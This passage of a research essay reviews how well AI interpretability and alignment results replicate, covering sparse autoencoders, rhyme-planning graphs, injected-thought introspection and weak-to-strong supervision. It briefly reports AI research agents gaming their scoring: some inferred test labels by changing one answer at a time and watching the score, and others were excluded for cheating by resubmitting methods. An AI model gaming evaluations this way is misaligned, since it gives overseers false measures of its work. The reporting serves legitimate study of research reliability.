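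*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, who had worked on the original analysis, were co-authors. The paper generalised the circles to a wider family of mathematical objects and found that networks used members of this family, but which ones a network learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on the same kind of problem and concluded that they used a different algorithm. The two groups studied very similar networks, so they disagreed more about interpretation than about measurements.

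Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm for modular addition itself. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), which also came across it, summarises the two as the "Clock" and the "Pizza". The Clock is the method Nanda's group had described. The Pizza instead starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

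|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and hardly points in any direction. A Pizza network's predictions should therefore be less certain for such pairs, while a Clock network's should not, so researchers can tell the two apart. A network's architecture partly determines which algorithm it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the different solutions.

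The method of analysis has transferred well, and later work has supported the claim that these networks put numbers on circles. The claim that the networks combine those numbers in the way Nanda's group described holds only for some of them. Establishing this took several groups years of work, even though anyone can retrain the network and the mathematics of the problem was already fully understood.

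### Circuits in language models

Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a type called induction heads. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter" because that word followed "Harry" the first time. Anthropic's models were closed, but other groups have found induction heads in nearly every open language model they have examined. Nanda, who worked on the original paper, later left Anthropic and released small open models and a software library for this kind of research. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia can now test a head on their own text, as Lin and Chanin (2026) show in *Welcome to the J-Space*.

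The researchers who first described induction heads also suggested that these heads might be the main way language models learn from examples in a prompt, though they considered their evidence weaker for large models. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared heads in a dozen models and found that this ability depended mostly on a different kind of attention head. The existence of induction heads is among the field's best-replicated findings, but the broader claim about their importance is less well supported.

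Another team, led by Kevin Wang, identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that isn't repeated. When the team ablated the rest of the network, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full network's preference for the right name. GPT-2's weights are public, so outsiders could check the figure on the same network. The task is now familiar enough that *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes it among its exercises for evaluating AI-generated research.

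The 87 percent is a faithfulness score, which measures how well a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that such scores are highly sensitive to apparently insignificant choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the network. For example, a researcher may set the other parts' outputs to zero or to their average over many similar sentences. The average retains information common to those sentences, such as that the next word is a name, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit may also have to determine that a name is needed.

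A score therefore depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. Someone with the paper and the weights but not the exact ablation code may get a very different score for the same 26 heads without making a mistake. Miller and colleagues released a library with many versions of the ablation procedure, so others can at least see how much a score depends on which version they use.

More recently, Quirke (2026) questioned what such tests establish, even when researchers agree on the procedure. Researchers often credit a head with a role, such as representing addition, if it passes three checks: the behaviour fails without the head, a simple linear test can read the relevant information from it, and restoring it brings the behaviour back. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, Quirke applied these checks to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then copied the activity of heads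 that had passed into a different prompt. If a head carried the result of a computation, copying its activity should have transferred that result, but it routinely did not.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the model's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a combination of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept:

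f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to represent each x with only a few. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

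Two groups published the method within weeks of each other in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used it on open models from the Pythia family, and Anthropic used it on a small closed model with one layer. Each had a language model write descriptions of the features and tested how well the descriptions predicted when a feature would be active. Both found features easier to describe than individual units. Neither was replicating the other, and they studied different models, so their numbers can't be compared. But they reached the same conclusion without copying each other's code, which is good evidence that the method transfers.

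Programming the loss exactly as written causes three problems. First, the autoencoder can halve every fᵢ and double W_d, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty, so the program has to fix the lengths of W_d's columns. Second, some features stop responding to any input and then receive no training signal, so Anthropic's team periodically restarted them. Third, the penalty makes active features too weak. If one feature should have the value 10, training minimises (10 − f)² + λf, and the best value is 10 − λ/2. Later teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided this by replacing the penalty with other ways of limiting how many features are active. Researchers have published all these remedies, so a newcomer today needs far less trial and error than one in 2023.

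In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found a more basic problem by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When they trained one with about 131,000 features twice on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. Someone who has a paper, its code and its data can therefore repeat the training perfectly and still not find the feature that the paper discusses. To study that feature, they need the original trained autoencoder. This is a clearer case for releasing weights than anything in the RECLAIM results. It also weakens the interpretation of features as the model's own basic concepts, since a real inventory of concepts should not change so much with the seed.

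Anthropic had reported striking features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested the same method on Llama, an open model, using autoencoders that others had already trained. The replicators reproduced Anthropic's results qualitatively, finding features that responded to a recognisable subject and changed the model's output when turned up. But they also found failures like the one in the title, and they warn against generalising from the successful examples that papers tend to show. They did not have the resources to test features exhaustively.

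In the same year as the seed study, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity, did better than classifiers built on an autoencoder's features when prompts were unlike those in the training data. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. It had full access to its own models and much experience with the method, so a lack of know-how is unlikely to explain the result. The result also doesn't contradict the 2023 papers, which claimed that features were easier to interpret but didn't show that they were better for practical tasks like this one.

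### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are meant to show how features combine to produce an answer. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. It also holds the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt. One feature's direct influence on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight, so researchers can draw the influences as a network of arrows.

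Open software soon followed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls circuit-tracer the open-source reference implementation, and Neuronpedia hosts graphs for selected models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training the transcoders. The company Goodfire tested the method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. This is a sensible first step for a group that can't check its graphs against Anthropic's.

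In one of Anthropic's best-known results, researchers concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes when writing poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model may end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and injected another word's feature, the ending changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

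In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for such planning in open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Computing a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest. They found rhyme planning, with a stronger signal in larger models. Ameisen had worked on Anthropic's original method, so the study shows that the finding extends to other models but does not show that outsiders could have established it from the paper.

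In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) used one consumer graphics card, four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and transcoders that others had trained. He split Anthropic's claim into three: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model represents the planned word there. The first claim held in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In two of them, the injected word became likely enough to change the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. But the position that worked was right next to the rhyming word, not at the line break. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was much smaller, so the position alone is weak evidence of planning.

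Jacopin then intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. With one model, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group, the measure he had chosen beforehand, rose from 21 to 38. But many of these lines contained the injected word itself, and without such lines the count fell from 17 to 0.

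His last test did not use transcoders. He took two poems that differed only in the final word of the third line and copied the model's entire state at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be chance. The test used one small model, and a larger one might plan where this one doesn't. Jacopin concludes that he reproduced the shape of Anthropic's graph but not its mechanism, and he doesn't claim to have refuted it.

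The missing details resemble those in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's paper did not state the intervention's strength, and the best setting in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25. In one case, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. He also found that earlier code had read the transcoder's input from the wrong place in the network. The error caused no crash, but the code reported rhyme features as active when their true value was exactly zero.

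Jacopin also repeated a different rhyming experiment, in which Jim Maar and colleagues had pushed models' activity along a chosen direction. Using their settings, he reproduced their main result on Llama 3.2 3B, a drop in the share of rhyming lines from 60 to 30 percent. But the same method made Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often.

### Noticing an injected thought

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025) tests whether a model can report on its own internal state. The researcher finds the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated task, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed it about 20 percent of the time. Because the researcher knows what was injected, the model's report can be checked against a known right answer, which ordinary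 questions about a model's thoughts don't provide.

Several groups tried this on open models:

| Replicators | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Detects injections, but the answer depends heavily on how the prompt is worded |
| *Latent Introspection* (2026) | Qwen-32B and two others | A signal in the answer probabilities, weaker in the final layers |
| Lederman and Mahowald (2026) | Large open models | Notice that something is odd without identifying the concept |
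| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 3.1 405B | No case that met Lindsey's strict criterion |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried many injection strengths and layers and found nothing that met the strict criterion. This result is compatible with the findings of Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, because a model that only detects an anomaly would fail a test that also requires identifying its content. *Latent Introspection* (2026) adds a reason to distrust negative results based on written answers. It examined the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers and found a signal that faded before the last layer, where the model chooses its words. It also switched the injection off before the model answered, so the injection could not affect the answer directly.

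*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also cites Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections. Detection accuracy rose to up to 95.5 percent with no false alarms, and the models named 71.2 percent of concepts they had not seen in training. Models may already be better at detecting injections than they normally show, or the training may have given them a new ability.

The method has been easy to apply to other models, since anyone with a model's weights can inject a concept. There is no figure for open models comparable to the 20 percent, because the replicators used different models, prompts and criteria. It remains an open question whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection, and Lindsey claims only a limited, functional form of introspection.

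### The global workspace and the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available.

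To find these representations, the researchers invented the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ they calculate how a small change in the model's activity h there would change its activity in the final layer, at the same word or any later one, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

They then convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary with the model's own output matrix W_U:

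lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The top-scoring tokens are the words this activity tends to make the model output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last. Researchers can also swap two concepts, such as "France" and "China", by exchanging the parts of h that correspond to them, and see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft, and he and two junior researchers replicated parts of it on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. His account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The tests on multilingual text and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks the failures could be due to a mistake by his team or to the weaker model.

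A third result was replicated, but its original interpretation may not hold. For questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the intermediate concept, France, changed the answer, as Anthropic had found. But swapping the answer, Paris, worked better at every point. Nanda suspects that the representations of France and Paris are so similar in this model that changing one partly changes the other. If so, swapping France would change the answer even if the model never reasoned through France. Anthropic's team had ruled this out for its own model, where swapping the intermediate concept worked better in the relevant layers.

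Nanda's group also went beyond the paper. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean", and suppressing them made the model worse at recognising puns and verse. The result is preliminary, but finding something new with the method is better evidence of experimental capability than matching a published figure. However, Nanda is not a typical outsider. He had worked on the induction-head and modular-addition papers, leads the team that reported the negative results on autoencoders, and could read the new paper before its release. In such a small field, a replication by another laboratory may still depend on people who learned the techniques from the originators or helped develop them.

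Two replications by people with no known contact had less success. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, even after its author increased the number of text samples from 30 to 150. *JLence*, a personal project that followed another writer's description of the method, tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and reproduced five of six findings. On the largest model, for example, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first for a question about the Eiffel Tower's city, six layers before the logit lens did. On the smallest, the logit lens predicted the model's next word at least as well as the J-lens in the middle layers, so the GPT-2 failure may be due to the model's size. It could also be due to a programming error, since there is no published J-lens result for GPT-2 to check against.

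*JLence* could not reproduce the finding that is most important for the workspace interpretation. Anthropic reports that when its researchers stopped Claude from using these representations, it still spoke fluently but lost its higher-order reasoning. On Gemma 2 9B, *JLence*'s version of this test reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 35.6 percent, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 31.8 percent. Changing "Spanish" to "French" inside Gemma also made it continue a Spanish text in French, whereas in Claude the same change affected only its answers to questions about the language.

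The test on Gemma removed a fixed set of 40 directions, whereas Anthropic's method picks a different small combination of directions for each input. A commenter on *A global workspace in language models* wrote that several people had seemed confused about how Anthropic defined the workspace, and that at least one had assumed it was a subspace of the model's activity. *JLence* also tried choosing directions for each input on the smaller models, without success. It still didn't use Anthropic's procedure, so the failure could mean either that small models lack the selective workspace or that the simplified test can't detect it.

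The lens itself is easy to rebuild. Nanda's team used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and a coding agent given the paper did most of the work well. Lin and Chanin offer ready-made lenses for 36 open models. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted the lens to models that also process images. They had to change the averaging because image tokens would otherwise have outweighed the text. Their swaps redirected answers in several model families.

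Seeing a word through the lens at some position does not show that the model uses it there. In *MicroLens* (2026), the word "Texas" was readable both at the word "Dallas" in a question and later at the question's last word. Swapping "Texas" at "Dallas" changed the answer in 92 to 98 percent of cases. Beyond a certain layer, swapping it at the last word almost never changed the answer, although it was just as readable there.

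### Claims about closed models

Outsiders can test whether open models plan rhymes, notice injected concepts or have a workspace, but not whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rhyme planned at the line break, whether Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections as often as reported and for the reported reasons, or whether removing the workspace from Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves it fluent. Those tests require reading or changing the model's internal activity, and paying users get only its text. Outsiders still could not run them if Anthropic published all its code and kept the models available indefinitely.

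Negative results from smaller models are hard to interpret. Jacopin's models are probably hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is secret, and Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features, at least ten times as many as the largest he used. When his result differed from Anthropic's, he could not tell whether the cause was the size of the model, the quality of the transcoder or an error in the original. Anthropic could always answer that the effect appears only in larger models. That may well be true, and Hanna and Ameisen's results support it for rhyming, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

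Replication by other large laboratories is only a partial solution. Nanda plans to try the J-lens on Google's Gemini, which could test the claims at a scale comparable to Claude's. But Gemini is closed too, so everyone else would have to trust his report as well as the original.

A closed model makes replication less difficult when it is the research tool than when it is the subject of the research. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small game-playing networks as rows of numbers and asked what the networks did and how to repair them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeated the idea with Claude Opus 5.5, added explicit grading rules, which the original lacked, and released every prompt, answer and score. Anyone can check whether a repaired network lands its spacecraft in the game, even without seeing how the language model found the repair.

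Researchers who work on closed models could also run their main experiment on an open model, as DeepSeek did for its mathematics score, and publish the trained tools from that run. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's claims about the closed model, but they could compare their own version of the method with a working example.

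## How much of a dormant alignment agenda its record could carry

Studies of laser builders, cancer laboratories and AI agents have measured how often people can repeat individual results. None of them estimated how much of a dormant alignment agenda a new team could recover from its record. The answer also depends on what the team wants to recover, which could be:

- the agenda's results, measured by the share that the team can reproduce;
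- the time and money that went into them, measured by the share that the team saves by having the record;
- the ability to do the next experiment, which includes choosing it and judging the outcome.

These measures can differ widely for the same agenda. A team might reproduce nine results out of ten and still be unable to continue, because the tenth is a trained model that all the later experiments use. Another team might match none of the published numbers but save years because it learned from the papers which approach worked.

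### Reproducing one result and reproducing five

RECLAIM gives a rough starting point for estimating the share of an agenda's results that could be reproduced. Given the usual mix of releases at NeurIPS, its strongest agent would reproduce about 30 percent of papers. If an agenda's papers resembled those in the test, the share would range from 12 percent for a group that had published only papers to 41 percent for one that had released everything. Alignment papers may be harder to reproduce because some of the best-known results concern closed models. Salunkhe and colleagues dropped 15 papers from their audit pool because the experiments needed a paid or closed service.

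Experiments in an agenda often build on each other. Suppose each of five results depends on the one before, and a skilled person has a 63.5 percent chance of reproducing each one, which was Raff's success rate. If the successes are independent, the chance of reproducing all five is 0.635⁵, or about 10 percent. This is only an illustration, and other equally reasonable assumptions would give very different figures.

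| Assumption | Chance of all five results |
|---|---|
| Independent successes, one attempt each | 10% |
| Half of all agendas have good records (90% per result), half have poor ones (37%) | 30% |
| Two independent routes to every result | 49% |
| A fifth of results are unrecoverable, and rebuilders repeat the others until they succeed | 33% |
| The trained model from the fourth result survives, so only the fifth is needed | 64% |

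Successes are unlikely to be independent, because the same people usually wrote all five papers and documented them with similar care. In the second row the average success rate is still 63.5 percent, but completing the chain is three times as likely. Nearly all of that chance comes from the well-documented agendas, which have a 59 percent chance each, while the others have less than 1 percent.

A second route helps if it can fail for different reasons, as when the physicists at Syracuse University hung their glass from a chain of bobs and didn't need to grease a thread. Repeating the same attempt helps less. An agent that fails through carelessness may succeed next time, but if the paper omits a setting that nobody would guess, even the twentieth attempt will probably fail. The last row shows the value of saving trained models, since a team that still has the model can skip all the steps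 that produced it.

### Effort saved

Let the original work cost 1 unit of effort. A new team spends c units trying to rebuild it from the record and succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the team starts again from nothing, at the original cost. Its expected spending is c + (1 − p), so the record saves

1 − (c + 1 − p) = p − c

Suppose a programme took ten person-years, and an attempt to rebuild it from the record takes two and succeeds 64 percent of the time. Using the record then saves 44 percent of the effort on average. If the chance of success is only 10 percent, using the record increases the average effort by 10 percent, and the team would do better to ignore it.

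The formula is pessimistic because a failed attempt usually teaches the team something, and a team that knows a method works can reinvent it faster than its originators invented it. The formula is also hard to apply to real cases because few papers report how much effort their results took.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong study

A real example shows what outsiders can do with a particular record. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are much more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI in which a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor:

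1. They train the small model on correct answers to a task and have it label new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They train a large model on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, the student 75 percent and the copy trained on correct answers 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

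The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task. When the models learned to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1. On language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it was about 0.25, and adding a confidence term to the training raised it to nearly 0.8. In its simplest form, the term replaces each label with a mixture:

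target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student gives it 0.2, and α is 0.5. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the target is 0.35, and training now favours "no". The student can therefore keep an answer to which it assigns a fairly high probability.

When OpenAI announced the study in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), it also released open-source code and launched a $10 million grant programme for research on aligning superhuman AI. Outsiders could repeat only some parts of the study.

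| Part of the study | What outsiders have | What they can redo |
|---|---|---|
| The three-step procedure | Paper and code | All of it, with any two models |
| 22 language datasets | Public data | The experiment, on open models |
| Chess puzzles | Public data | The experiment, on open models |
| ChatGPT preference data | A description | Only a similar experiment on other data |
| Models spanning a ten-million-fold range of training compute | A description | The general trend, but not the published curves |

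EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the procedure with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21, which is too few to rule out chance. This agrees with the original study's graphs, where the term makes little difference to models of about this size. The term's large benefit appeared with a much bigger gap between the models, so EleutherAI's experiment could not test the study's most impressive result.

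The EleutherAI team also ran its own experiments, such as having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Most of these variations brought no consistent gain. The team could evidently design and run follow-up experiments, but it warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models. It didn't say in its post whether the original authors had helped.

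Weak-to-strong research is still active. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) developed a mathematical theory of when the student can outperform its teacher, and advised against training the student for too long on the teacher's labels. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the original weak-to-strong paper, have continued the work at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they and Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running in parallel. Import AI (2026) covered the study in April.

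Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on public data about which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring against the test data. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by 0.5 points, which could be noise.

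The agenda therefore survived after its authors changed employers, but partly because some of them continued working on it. EleutherAI's work is better evidence of how much the published record could carry. It suggests that outsiders could recover the procedure and the main effect with modest resources, because the original authors had defined a problem that anyone can study with any two models. Outsiders could not recover the results that depended on OpenAI's largest models and private data.

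### Agents that can run experiments but not choose them

A team reviving an agenda would probably give much of the engineering to AI agents, and a recent study suggests agents could do this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and asked agents to answer them. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access, but could not see the original papers.

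The Claude Opus 4.8 agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The original authors graded the papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

Both authors noted that the agents started with hypotheses similar to theirs. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them at the first bad result. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that all such signals would, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

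The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have redesigned the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The agents had less information than a team with a dormant agenda's record would have, so the study tests research judgement rather than what a record can supply.

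### Agents with a score to improve

Agents have done much better on alignment problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on three to five tests and tried again.

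For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

They then took the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's score on a further test that the agents had never seen.

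The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

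In another experiment, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same survey of published methods, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would do without the written record, or that a later team of agents would gain little from a dormant agenda's ideas.

These agents and those that Kirgis and colleagues studied both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the tests seem to explain the difference between them. An agent with a good score to improve doesn't need to know when a result is convincing, because whoever built the tests has already decided that. If an alignment group leaves behind a trustworthy way to score new methods, it passes on some of its judgement as tests others can run. But such tests are hard to build. When the agents could improve their score on only one test at a time, their methods did not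 generalize. Anthropic also cautions that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Whether later tools make revival easier

An agenda revived after ten years will benefit from better tools. Agents have already made it easy to attempt a reproduction many times. The system in *What Papers Don't Tell You* filled gaps in papers by examining related code, which suggests that some omissions will matter less as agents improve. Open models are also getting larger, so outsiders may eventually be able to repeat experiments that once needed a company's private models.

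But better tools also reduce the work of starting again. If a programme took ten person-years and new agents could redo it from scratch in one, using its record can save at most one person-year. The record would then be useful mainly for its questions, its tests and its evidence that something works.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to distrust a revival that appears to go well. It distinguishes a research programme that is known to have failed from one whose results look convincing but contain serious errors nobody has noticed. It argues that the second is a real danger in alignment because many of the tasks are hard to define and for people to check. Agents could make a systematic mistake that neither they nor their supervisors spot.

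This danger is greater when the people who started the agenda are gone. Nguyen could see what was wrong with the agent's reasoning partly because he had spent months on the same question. The AI reviewers also recommended rejection in most cases, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Cheating is easier to catch than honest error, though it still takes effort. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' runs and excluded 2.4 percent for cheating, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Later tools will therefore probably help most with reproducing published results, where there is a number to check against. They will help less with new experiments, unless a reliable test survives from the agenda or the field still has people who can judge the work.

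### What to add to a record

A group can improve its record while it still exists, and different additions prevent different losses.

| Addition | Loss it prevents | What a later team would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, with logs | Repeating dead ends, and not recognising familiar symptoms | The reasons why the group tried them |
| Notebooks | Forgetting why the group chose a setting, or which sample or dataset it used | Anything the group did without noticing |
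| Checkpoints, the weights saved during training | Having to repeat every earlier step, and getting different features from a new random seed | How to tell good training from bad on a new model |
| Recorded work sessions | Habits that nobody thinks to write down | Feedback on the viewer's own mistakes |
| Difficulty reports | Giving up too soon, or persisting with a faulty set-up | The skill itself |
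| Tests that score new methods | Having no way to judge the next result | Judgement about questions the tests don't cover |

The evidence for these additions comes from separate cases, such as the Moscow notebooks and the videos that helped beginners in the Boston biology trial, and nobody has compared them. The two breast-cell laboratories might have noticed much sooner that they mixed tissue differently if each had watched a recording of the other.

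Research by agents should make failed runs easier to keep. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents record every negative result by default. But someone still has to release the logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83 percent, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a run had been released for only 38 percent.

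Chen and colleagues went further and checked their record as they produced it. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training a model, and nobody could change the paper once results came in. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two disagreed or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. A human group could use the same check before publishing. It would catch details that are in the code but missing from the paper, but not a reason that exists only in someone's memory.

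Some additions take much more work than others. Saving checkpoints and logs mostly takes storage space, and a difficulty report takes a few lines if the group has counted its attempts. Recorded sessions are quick to make but slow to watch, so they need an index. A group with only a few weeks left should probably save its models, logs and tests first, because it can't recreate them later, and then record its members explaining a few runs that went wrong.

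### A test with silent authors

A group could measure what its record carries by having outsiders rebuild its work while the authors are available but say nothing. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this design, since the authors of each paper stayed out of the research and then graded it. But they withheld the papers, and a test of the record would provide them. It could work as follows:

1. The group picks results by a fixed rule, freezes the record, and agrees in advance what would count as success.
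2. The organisers randomly assign each result to rebuilders who may question the authors or to rebuilders who may not.
3. Rebuilders in the silent condition write down every question they would have asked, with the date.
4. When time runs out, the authors answer those questions, and the rebuilders continue.
5. Rebuilders who succeed then choose and run a further experiment. The authors grade it without knowing which condition it came from.

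The share of successes would measure how many results can be reproduced from the papers alone. Comparing the rebuilders' hours with those spent on the original work would measure how much effort the papers save. The grades in the last step would give some idea of whether the rebuilders could continue the research.

The unanswered questions might be the most useful product. The authors could sort them into those the record already answers, those they can answer from memory, and those they can't answer. The group could then add what it remembers to the record. If most of the failures came from questions that even the authors couldn't answer, losing the authors would matter less than people fear.

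If rebuilders succeeded 60 percent of the time without help and 85 percent with it, the organisers would need about 50 results in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few alignment groups have published that many, so several would have to take part. Using agents would be cheaper, but humans should make some of the attempts, because an agent may fail because of its own weakness rather than a gap in the record.

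The test would still be easier than a real revival because the software would be recent, the rebuilders would belong to the same research community as the authors, and groups that volunteered would probably have better records than most. The organisers could reduce the software advantage by giving the same frozen record to new rebuilders five years later.
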